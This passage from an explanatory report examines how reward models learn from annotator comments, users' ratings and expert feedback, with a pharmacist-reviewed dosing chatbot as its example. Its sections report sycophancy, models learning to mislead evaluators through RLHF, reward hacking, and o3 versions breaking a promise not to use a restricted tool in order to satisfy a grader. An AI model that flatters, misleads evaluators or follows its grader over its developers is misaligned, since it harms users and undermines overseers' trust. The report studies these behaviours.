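| Nothing (the original model as judge) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

Learning from justifications improved on the original model by four points, compared with six for learning from the choice alone. The scalar reward models described earlier learned from the same answers and all scored at least 91.5.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one answer is better from the choice alone, and that this works better than following people's explanations. They think the whole format is harder than scalar scoring, because the model must in effect score both answers and then compare them. They also warn that their dataset was small, covered general topics and let annotators write freely, so a different domain or more structured comments might lead to another conclusion.

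The category scores support that warning. Most of the deficit comes from Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code, where the model trained on justifications scored below the original model. On Chat-Hard, which the researchers consider closest to their training data, it scored highest of all versions in the table. Its lead over the model trained on the bare choice was 2.2 points, or ten of the category's 456 tasks, so it may be luck. Still, the result looks more like a failure to carry reasons about everyday questions over to mathematics than a general failure of reasons.

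Another possible explanation is that the loss function weights every word equally when a model learns to reproduce text. If an 80-word justification is followed by a one-word verdict, only one prediction in 81 directly trains the choice. The other 80 teach the model which phrases annotators use and how they order their points. During testing, the model also has to write its own justification first, and a mistake there can lead it to the wrong verdict.

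OpenAI had a similarly disappointing result three years earlier with *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a model that searched the web and cited its sources. Raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, compared the answers on several qualities and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers trained on the overall verdict alone. When they also trained the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, its accuracy did not improve significantly.

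This is limited evidence about comments, because the annotations were marks and scores, not free text. In 90% of comparisons, raters could also skip everything except the overall verdict, so many annotations were probably missing. In the same project, each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. If annotating each comparison takes as long as making a second one, the annotations have to raise accuracy by more than that to be worth the time.

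### Checking a model's critique against a person's

Two groups at Alibaba have since used comments differently, in work on generative reward models, which write a critique of the answers before giving a verdict. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

With only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses earns this reward half the time. Suppose the model compares the original paracetamol answer with a corrected version and picks the corrected one because "its tone is warmer". It earns the full reward, and training makes that kind of reason more likely. In mathematics, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer because a problem has countless possible answers.

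Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques, and that some models did worse. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a critique as flawed if it did not match the human one, so these figures include critiques that made a true but minor point and missed the annotator's main one. *R-Align* (2026) likewise argues that benchmarks that check only the verdict often cannot distinguish valid reasoning from superficial shortcuts.

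Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a reward for reasons that match a person's. A language model extracts the core arguments from the human comment and from the reward model's critique, leaves out the nitpicks, and computes an overlap score called F1:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's arguments that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's arguments that the model found. Suppose a pharmacist objects to the adult dose and to the lack of a warning about cold remedies. If the model mentions only the dose, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If it mentions the dose, the tone and the length, its precision falls to 0.33 and its F1 to 0.4. The two irrelevant points don't lower recall, and Wang, Wang and colleagues found that using recall alone tended to cause reward hacking.

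The overlap then enters a combined reward:

| Output of the reward model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique's reasons count. A critique gets no reward if the verdict is wrong, even if its reasons are good. The researchers found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, and that accuracy fell without this rule.

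The extra reward also lets the model learn from easy pairs. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for each pair and compares each output's reward with the group's average. If eight outputs all reach the right verdict, a reward for the verdict alone is 1 for every output, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. If λ = 1 and three of the eight also give sound reasons, those three get a reward of 2 while the average is 1.375. The other five fall below the average, so training favours the sound reasons.

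The method depends on how well the overlap score identifies sound critiques. The researchers checked this on 49 examples they had labelled by hand. The version they used in training, in which GPT-5 mini makes the comparison, agreed with 42 of the labels (86%), though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Seeing the human comments clearly helped. Without them, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels only 49% of the time.

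### From commented answers to the rest

Most preference datasets have no comments, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to estimate the combined reward from the prompt, the two answers and the reward model's critique. They trained it on HelpSteer3, using the overlap score for the targets, and then used it to supply the bonus for reasons on pairs without comments. The reward model's critiques change as it trains, so they updated MetaRM at every step. A version trained once and then frozen became steadily less accurate.

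A simpler scheme, which rewarded reasons on the commented pairs and only verdicts on the rest, did worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. The researchers blame the inconsistency between the two rewards. The pharmacists would also comment on some answers and only rate others, so adding a bonus wherever there is a comment could be worse than ignoring the comments.

The main comparison used a model with 7 billion parameters and 164,000 pairs. The paper reports an average score of 0.648 on seven benchmarks, against 0.616 for the same training without the reward for reasons. The 0.648 figure appears to be a mistake, because the seven scores printed beside it average 0.634. Using that average reduces the gain from 3.2 percentage points to 1.9. The method still scored higher on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

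Even at 0.648, RM-NLHF was not the best reward model of its size. Three 8-billion-parameter scalar models scored between 0.657 and 0.687 on the same benchmarks, although they had different base models and training data. With 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF scored 0.730, above the 0.718 of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. A small team that wants a small, fast reward model would therefore have no reason to choose this method for accuracy alone.

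The difference was larger between chatbots trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward models. In head-to-head comparisons on Arena-Hard-v2.0, the chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% and the one trained with the verdict-only reward model won 39.4%, with the rest tied. The RM-NLHF chatbot's answers were also shorter, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. But its lead was 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and under 6 when Kimi K2.5 was.

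### A second test of the same idea

Wang, Liu and colleagues treated the HelpSteer3 comments as a list of separate points. A language model matches each point with at most one of the reward model's reasons, so one vague sentence cannot count as several matches. The reward for the reasons is their average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come first.

Suppose the pharmacist made two points, and the model's first and third reasons match them. The share of reasons that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the irrelevant reason had come first, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. The researchers multiply the average precision by the verdict's score, which is 0 or 1. A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore scores 0, whereas RM-NLHF would still give it 1.

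They trained two models with this reward and with the verdict alone, keeping everything else the same. The total in the table is the average of the RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores.

| Base model | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3 | 84.6 |

These gains are larger than RM-NLHF's and harder to attribute only to imitation of the annotators, because the benchmarks have their own labels. When the researchers used the 30-billion-parameter versions to train a chatbot, it scored 69.1% on creative writing with reasons and 62.0% without. On hard prompts, it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margins of error.

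Training on verdicts alone also changed the reasons a model gave. Before training, 18% of one model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. After training on verdicts, 62% did. The model seemed to pick a winner and then praise it. Adding a reward for reasons cut the share to almost zero. The overlap between the model's reasons and the points people made fell from 25% to 21% under verdict-only training and rose to 37% when the reasons were also rewarded.

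The improvement in reasons barely extended to creative writing, where different annotators had written the comments. The overlap there was 24% before training and 25% after training with reasons. Verdict-only training lowered it to 17%, so the comments mainly prevented a decline. Training a reward model on general comments might therefore do little to improve its reasons for judging answers about drug interactions until pharmacists had commented on some of those answers.

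Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because nothing in the reward connected them to the verdicts, and the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Comments helped when added to the human choice but could not replace it.

### Critiques written by a model

If comments are scarce, a language model can write critiques instead. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) added a model-written critique to each answer in 5,000 preference pairs. They then trained a scalar reward model to score each answer with its critique as part of the input.

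The benefit of critiques depended on which model wrote them and which model the reward model was built on. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the average of the four RewardBench categories from 50% to 58% for a reward model built on LLaMA 2 7B, and from 56% to 68% for one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. Critiques from a small chat version of LLaMA 2 lowered the LLaMA 2 7B reward model's average to 47%. A third reward model, built on Command R, which Cohere had already trained on many human preferences, averaged 69% without critiques, 70% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 61% with critiques from Cohere's Command R+.

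Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, because a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. With Command R+'s critiques, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 ordinary pairs, or about 18 ordinary pairs for each pair with a critique. The advantage of Command R+'s critiques shrank as the data grew and had nearly vanished at 200,000 pairs.

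The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of critiques, because part of the gain came from overcoming a very poor starting point. With 5,000 pairs and no critiques, the reward models built on base models chose the better answer in only 20% to 25% of the Chat tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. They had failed to learn properly from so little data. In the scaling experiment, accuracy on Chat rose to 91% with 10,000 pairs.

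These critiques also differ from the pharmacists' comments in that the reward model needs one for every answer it scores. The pharmacists can't write that many, so the critic has to be a model, and its knowledge limits what the reward model can gain. If a critique favors the 4 g answer because it doesn't account for the patient being a child, it could make the score worse. The results show that a second model's assessment helps a weak reward model during scoring, but not that a reward model trained on human comments learns the reasons in them.

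### Rewards for marked passages

A comment can also show where an answer goes wrong. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to give each word its own reward. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and marks the good and bad passages that the critique refers to. Every word in a good passage gets +1, every word in a bad passage gets −1, and all other words get 0. A reward model then learns to write the critique and mark the passages itself.

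Text2Grad would give −1 to the words "4 g in 24 hours" in the paracetamol answer and +1 to the advice to check with a doctor. A conventional reward model gives one score at the end of the answer, and the reinforcement learning algorithm usually discounts that score for earlier words. With a typical discount of 0.95 per word, a word 20 places before the end receives 36% of the score (0.95²⁰). Under Text2Grad, the wrong dose receives the full penalty wherever it appears in the answer.

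The table compares Text2Grad with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that here used one score per answer. The last column gives the results when GPT-4o marked the passages without first writing out its reasoning. The policies were Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

| Task and measure | PPO | Text2Grad | Without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
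| Code (solved at the first attempt) | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| General questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 32.4% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

On code and general questions, marking passages without giving reasoning worked less well than giving a single score. Marking the location of a fault is therefore not enough, and a misplaced mark can do harm by penalising correct words. Labelling about 70% of the words in each summary instead of about 30% lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, because most of the added labels were on verbs and function words.

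Nearly all of this feedback came from GPT-4o. The exception is a test on Scheurer and colleagues' Reddit summaries, which came with human comments. Rewards based on the human feedback gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, slightly below the 0.291 from GPT-4o's feedback and well above PPO's 0.262. Human comments can evidently work in this method, though GPT-4o already has the knowledge needed to judge a summary.

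On general questions, the reward model found only 22% of the words that GPT-4o had marked as bad, and GPT-4o had marked fewer than half of the words that the reward model marked as bad. The researchers argue that missing a fault matters less than marking a correct word as wrong, because a missed word merely gets no reward. But if a chatbot gives advice on doses, the missed fault may be a wrong dose.

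### Copying a reason and being checked against it

The justification experiment and the two Alibaba studies all used comments that Nvidia collected from annotators, yet they reached opposite results. Differences in how they used the comments in training may explain much of this.

A model trained to copy comments has to predict the annotator's exact words. If the annotator wrote "this is the adult limit", the model is penalized for writing "the dose is too high for a six-year-old", even though that sentence is just as good. When a comment is only used to check the model's reasoning, the model can reason in its own way and at any length, because the comment affects the reward only through the points it makes.

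Checking also provides examples of bad reasons. A model that copies justifications is trained only on what annotators wrote, so it never learns that "its tone is warmer" is a poor reason to prefer one dose to another. In reinforcement learning, the model produces such reasons itself and gets a lower reward for them. It is also trained on its own critiques, which it will have to rely on when it scores new answers.

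But the studies differ in so many other ways that they cannot settle the matter.

| Method | Source of the reasons | Reward model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying justifications | Annotators | Llama 3.1, 70B | The bare choice on the same pairs |
| Predicting extra annotations | Raters' marks and scores | Scalar, from GPT-3 | The overall verdict alone |
| RM-NLHF | Annotators, extended by MetaRM | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | A reward for the verdict alone |
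| Matching separate points | Annotators, split up by GPT-5 | Qwen3, 14B and 30B | A reward for the verdict alone |
| Adding critiques to answers | Language models | Scalar, 7B and 35B | The same pairs without critiques |
| Text2Grad | Mostly GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8B | One score per answer |

Unlike Llama 3.1, the models in the Alibaba studies had learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning began. The studies also use different benchmarks, so a gain of four points in one can't be compared with a loss of two in another. Nobody has trained the same base model on the same comments both by copying and by checking.

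The studies also don't compare writing comments with spending the same time on more ratings, which is the choice the pharmacists face. In every study, the version without comments used the same answers and ignored the reasons, but received no extra ratings in place of the comments. A fair test would split the panel's hours equally between ratings alone and ratings with comments, then train the same model on each set. Pharmacists who had taken no part in either half would then judge which model was better at recognising dangerous answers.

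## Users' approval and the case for experts

Parents who use the chatbot can also rate its answers, with a thumbs up or down, and they far outnumber the pharmacists on the panel. Whether their ratings could replace the panel's depends on what a rating measures. It may reflect whether the user liked the answer, whether the answer helped the user later, or whether it was correct.

Pleasing the parent and helping the child usually go together, since a clear and correct reply tends to do both. The table gives three cases in which a reply does one but not the other.

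| Case | Did the parent like it? | Did it serve her later? | Was it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks how much of her own sleeping medicine would keep the child quiet on a flight, and the chatbot refuses | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| She has given the child 2 g of paracetamol today and hopes to hear that this is fine, but the chatbot tells her it is over the limit | Probably not | Yes, if she acts on it | Yes |
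| She asks for the child's limit, and the chatbot confidently gives 4 g | Yes | No | No |

Even a correct answer can serve someone badly. An accurate warning about the liver might frighten a parent so much that she leaves a high fever untreated. A pharmacist reading the transcript could confirm that the warning was accurate but would not learn whether she treated the fever.

### Justified refusals

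Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. In WildReward's training data, 572 labels (about 0.3%) came from such complaints, and Peng and colleagues used a language model to correct them.

The researchers then trained the smaller version of WildReward with and without the corrections. They tested both on two parts of the RM-Bench benchmark, one where the reward model should prefer a refusal and one where it should prefer a helpful answer.

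| Training labels | Prefers a justified refusal | Prefers a helpful answer to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| 572 labels corrected | 90.4% | 72.0% |

At 28.5%, the reward model did worse than guessing, so training on the uncorrected labels had led it to score answers above refusals when a refusal was correct. The corrections fixed this but made the model worse at identifying when a refusal was unnecessary. A chatbot trained with the corrected model might refuse some ordinary questions about doses. If both mistakes matter equally, the corrections still helped overall, because the average of the two scores rose from 63% to 81%.

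The same corrections helped less when Peng and colleagues left out the positive examples they had recovered from neutral messages, raising the score on refusals only from 39.7% to 68.3%. Refusals are probably rare in the data, so a few hundred labels may provide much of what the reward model learns about them.

The result is good evidence that users' disapproval is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. A language model corrected the labels here, so the result is not evidence that only experts can do so. A pharmacist would be more useful when the decision to refuse depends on knowledge the model lacks.

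### Unwelcome truths

People who ask for advice often hope to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot tells them so. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of the chatbots were sycophantic, meaning they affirmed the user excessively. Their users rated themselves about 25% higher on having been in the right, and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship, than the other users did. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people read a reply about an imagined conflict.

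Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbots more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that people also rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher, so training on such ratings would reward flattery.

The experiments provide stronger evidence that people approve of agreement than that it harmed them. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, and the researchers relied on a Reddit community's verdict for the imagined ones. The researchers also measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

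Users may be partly able to tell pleasant advice from good advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most users who had a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better. Asking parents separately whether they liked an answer and whether it was good advice might therefore help. It would not remove the problem, since the 9% difference came from a question about quality.

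### Errors the user cannot see

Users can't mark down an error that they don't notice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with medical advice in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. Four physicians assessed a language model's answers to 150 questions from a telemedicine site and rated 44% of them as low in accuracy. In three experiments, 300 members of the public then read some of the model's answers and some by doctors. On average, they rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow the advice.

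A more recent experiment suggests that users notice more than this. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common health problems, five of them inaccurate. Participants judged the inaccurate answers wrong 58% of the time and right 23% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. They judged the accurate answers wrong 14% of the time and right 75% of the time. The researchers classified the answers themselves, without a clinician, and had asked an AI system to write inaccurate answers, which may have made the errors easy to spot. They also asked people directly whether each answer was accurate, which someone pressing a thumbs up may not consider.

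Even if users notice most errors, training favours the ones they miss. Answers with obvious errors get low ratings and become less common, while answers with convincing errors are still rewarded. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training raised human approval by 6% to 14%, depending on the task, but barely improved correctness. The people evaluating the answers made more mistakes after the model was trained, and in particular accepted more wrong answers.

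Users' ratings can become a better measure once users have seen the consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Transcripts with signs that the chatbot had led the user to adopt a false belief got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted, and those users often expressed regret.

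A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after the paracetamol answer would come too early to reflect any harm. Asking the parent the next day might reveal some of it, but only if the parent had connected the harm to the answer. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the ratings cover whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

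OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes the company made to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, the combined model did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI also had expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model at length, and some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

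The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes. The episode therefore supports the case against using thumbs ratings, but it does not show how much they contributed to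 the problem.

The testers' remarks contained information that the scores lacked. OpenAI later called its decision wrong and promised to block releases based on such remarks, even when A/B tests look good. But it had not explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Its release checks also included no automatic test for sycophancy.

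"Slightly off" also doesn't identify a specific fault, so developers could not have turned it into a label or a rewrite. OpenAI didn't report how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so readers can't judge how reliable the testers' unease is. The pharmacists' form could avoid part of this problem by asking a specific question, such as whether the chatbot agreed with something it should have corrected, and leaving the comment box for unexpected faults.

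In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring the reward closer to what serves the user, but it would not reveal that the chatbot had given a wrong dose if the dose happened to do no harm.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta measured the effects of a similar reward in a controlled test. Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer, because its meaning is clear and there are enough hearts to train on. Hearts also correlated with continued use. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of hearts in their first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But people who return to a chatbot have not necessarily received good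 advice, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery also made people more willing to return.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. Each version of the chatbot then answered about a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
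|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in 1,000 originally got a heart, so the 28% gain is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also ended conversations too early, which led to the "Sending Love!" farewells described earlier.

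A more serious weakness for the pharmacists is that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The model also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons and so measures how far the chatbot moved from the annotators' preferences. A defender of users' ratings could argue that the annotators were wrong about what users need, and the experiment can't settle this because it had no independent measure of whether people got better help. The repeated farewells are clearer evidence of a fault, because few users would want a chatbot to say goodbye after every message.

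### Models that side with their grader

In these examples, the reward itself was flawed. Another risk is that the policy learns to base its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, even if it has the information to do what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

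To measure the tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each favoring what it learned its grader rewards, the model is following the grader over its developers.

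They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
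|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded. On coding-style questions, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more on some tests than others.

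Suppose the pharmacists' chatbot became reward-seeking and its reward came from parents' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Even if it had learned the child's dose limit from its training text, it might tell the parent who had given 2 g that there was nothing to worry about. A reward based on the pharmacists' judgements would make that answer less attractive. But the chatbot would then aim to satisfy pharmacists, which is not quite the same as being correct, and it might behave differently where it expected no pharmacist's standard to apply.

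This is an extrapolation from the experiment. The grader in the documents was an automated process, not a group of people, and the researchers did not compare models trained on users' ratings with models trained on experts' ratings. Changing the raters can improve what the grader rewards, but the results give no reason to think it would stop a model from seeking reward.

### What experts could add

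The case for experts is strongest where users can't detect an answer's errors, as with the 4 g limit. A pharmacist can recognise that error at once. She also has no personal interest in hearing that 2 g was safe, and can judge a refusal without being annoyed at having been refused.

Experts' comments may add to this. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), experts and users both judged health advice that a language model had based on the users' diary entries. The experts gave generally positive scores but suggested many improvements, and their comments were more critical than the users'. As in the GPT-4o episode, a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed some of the criticism.

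The studies described here do not prove that training on experts' feedback produces a better chatbot. To show that, researchers would have to collect users' and experts' ratings of the same answers, train one chatbot on each set, and compare how well people fared with each chatbot's advice. None of the studies did this. They mostly show what is wrong with users' approval, and leave open whether experts, a language model or a table of doses would be the best remedy.

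Experts can also be swayed by how an answer reads. Shekar and colleagues found that experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. If training can teach a policy to produce errors that ordinary evaluators miss, it could in principle teach it to produce errors that pharmacists miss, though pharmacists should miss fewer because they know more. Experts may also disagree, in which case their feedback doesn't give a single standard of correctness.

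### What users know better

Han and colleagues argue the opposite. Users have goals and values that annotators following a rulebook may not share, and a chatbot's purpose is to serve its users. A real parent knows whether they understand "liver enzymes" and whether "ask your pharmacist" is any use at three in the morning, while a pharmacist playing a parent can only guess.

Some evidence suggests that feedback from a wide range of users is valuable in itself. Peng and colleagues built training sets of equal size, one with feedback from ten times as many users as the other. Reward models trained on feedback from more users consistently did better on RM-Bench. That benchmark includes mathematics, code and safety, so the benefit was not limited to matters of taste.

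Sharma and colleagues raise another objection to overruling users. Their finding about thumbs ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which is not always harmful. They argue that people's values are their own to discover, so a chatbot that replaces a user's values with its own can take something from that user, even if it is well meant. The same would apply to a chatbot that enforced a pharmacist's values. Whether to accept drowsiness in return for less pain is partly the patient's decision, and an expert can explain the risks without knowing how much the patient minds them.

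This reply is convincing about needs and preferences, but the safe limit for a six-year-old doesn't depend on what the parent prefers. Parents should judge whether an answer was clear and usable, and pharmacists whether it was correct and safe.

Parents' ratings could also help the panel decide what to read. If one answer in ten were wrong, and parents judged answers as accurately as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did, 32% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, compared with 3% of those they accepted. The pharmacists would therefore find errors much faster by reading rejected answers than by reading answers at random. The panel would still need to read a sample of accepted answers, because those would include the errors that parents found convincing.

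How developers combine the two kinds of rating also affects which answer scores higher. Suppose a warm answer with the wrong dose gets 0.3 from the pharmacists and 1.0 from parents, while a blunt but correct one gets 0.9 and 0.3. Adding the scores favours the wrong dose by 1.3 to 1.2. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts for their own chatbot only if the helpfulness score is high enough. If the parents' score counted only when the pharmacists' score reached 0.8, the warm answer would total 0.3 and the blunt one 1.2.

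## What the work costs in people, time and computing

Parents' ratings cost the developers almost nothing, but a pharmacist's time costs money, whether the developers hire her or the hospital releases her from other work. The project also needs resources besides her time.

| Need | What it involves | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and logging | A form beside the chat and a stored record for every answer | Mostly at the start |
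| Guidelines and training | A definition for each score, rules for hard cases, practice ratings | At the start and whenever the standard changes |
| Raters' hours | Reading, looking things up, scoring, commenting | With every rating |
| Quality checks | Several ratings per answer and a second look at some of them | With every batch |
| Privacy and consent | Removing personal details, getting permission to train on the feedback | At the start and with every real conversation |
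| Computing | Running the chatbot, training the reward model and the policy | With every training run |

Developers have to settle a lot in advance. In Nvidia's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, Wang and colleagues defined every point on five scales. On the correctness scale, a 3 means that an answer mixes correct and incorrect information. The paracetamol answer fits that description, but the pharmacist gave it a 2 because the one wrong number could harm a child. Her panel would need its own definitions that consider how dangerous an error is as well as how much of the answer is wrong.

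The guidelines also list eleven reasons to skip a task, including a request for medical advice. An annotator who followed them would have skipped the paracetamol question, so the dataset can't replace the pharmacists' own work. Another reason is personal information, such as a name or phone number, anywhere in the conversation. Real parents will include such details when they describe a child's illness, and someone has to remove them before outsiders read the chat. Pharmacists who play parents can avoid this problem by inventing patients, but they still have to agree to the use of their feedback for training, as Nvidia's annotators did through the companies that hired them.

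Quality checks also discard work that developers have already paid for. Nvidia's team kept only the three most similar judgements on each pair, so it discarded 40% of the judgements when five people had rated a pair. If the three it kept differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair.

### Waiting for ratings

The plan that takes the least effort is to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the chatbot and wait for ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* shows how slowly they can arrive. Google gave its programmers a coding assistant with these buttons beside each answer. Over nine weeks in 2025, a sample of 372 people exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200, or 0.6%. Everyone in the sample had made more than ten requests, so occasional users don't explain the low rate. The researchers attribute it to a lack of motivation to interrupt work.

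If the 20 pharmacists each used their chatbot for 20 turns a day and rated it as rarely as Google's programmers did, their 400 turns would yield 2.4 ratings a day. Collecting 10,000 ratings would take about 4,200 days, or more than 11 years. At the same rate, a public chatbot with 100,000 turns a day would collect 10,000 ratings in 17 days. Waiting for ratings to accumulate can therefore work with parents but not with a small panel.

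Developers can get more feedback from the same conversations by looking for approval or annoyance in what users type after each reply. A language model found such signs in about 8% of the turns in Google's sample, 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At that rate, the pharmacists would produce 10,000 signals in about ten months. But the model's labels matched those of two researchers in only 75% of the cases the researchers checked, and most of the signals it found were negative.

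### A budget for 10,000 answers

The alternative is to commission the ratings. Suppose 20 pharmacists share 10,000 answers, with three of them rating each answer and spending five minutes on each rating. The work takes 2,500 hours. If each pharmacist gives five hours a week, they finish in 25 weeks, after 1,500 ratings each.

The five minutes per rating is an assumption, and the total changes in proportion to it. A pharmacist who knows the children's limit by heart could judge the paracetamol answer in one minute. She might need ten minutes or more for a question about a patient who takes eight medicines, because there are 28 possible pairs to check. At two minutes per rating the total would be 1,000 hours, and at ten minutes it would be 5,000.

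Companies that recruit experts for AI developers advertise what they pay. Mercor, a San Francisco company and one of the largest, offers $75 to $120 an hour in its job listing *Pharmacist* and $90 to $150 in *Staff Pharmacist*. Applicants for the *Pharmacist* job need at least two years' experience and must be able to check a whole list of medicines for interactions, which is close to what the panel does.

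Rates vary much more between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis by the job board AITraining.jobs of adverts from 7 November to 4 December 2026, compares pay for medical and nursing work on 15 platforms. The platforms' median rates ranged from $37 to $180 an hour, although the adverts cover many jobs besides pharmacy.

A hospital could use its own staff instead. The average US pharmacist salary in 2025 was about $140,180, according to Becker's Hospital Review, or $67 an hour for a 40-hour week.

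| Basis for the rate | Dollars per hour | Cost of 2,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average US salary, 2025 | 67 | $168,000 |
| Mercor's first listing | 75–120 | $188,000–$300,000 |
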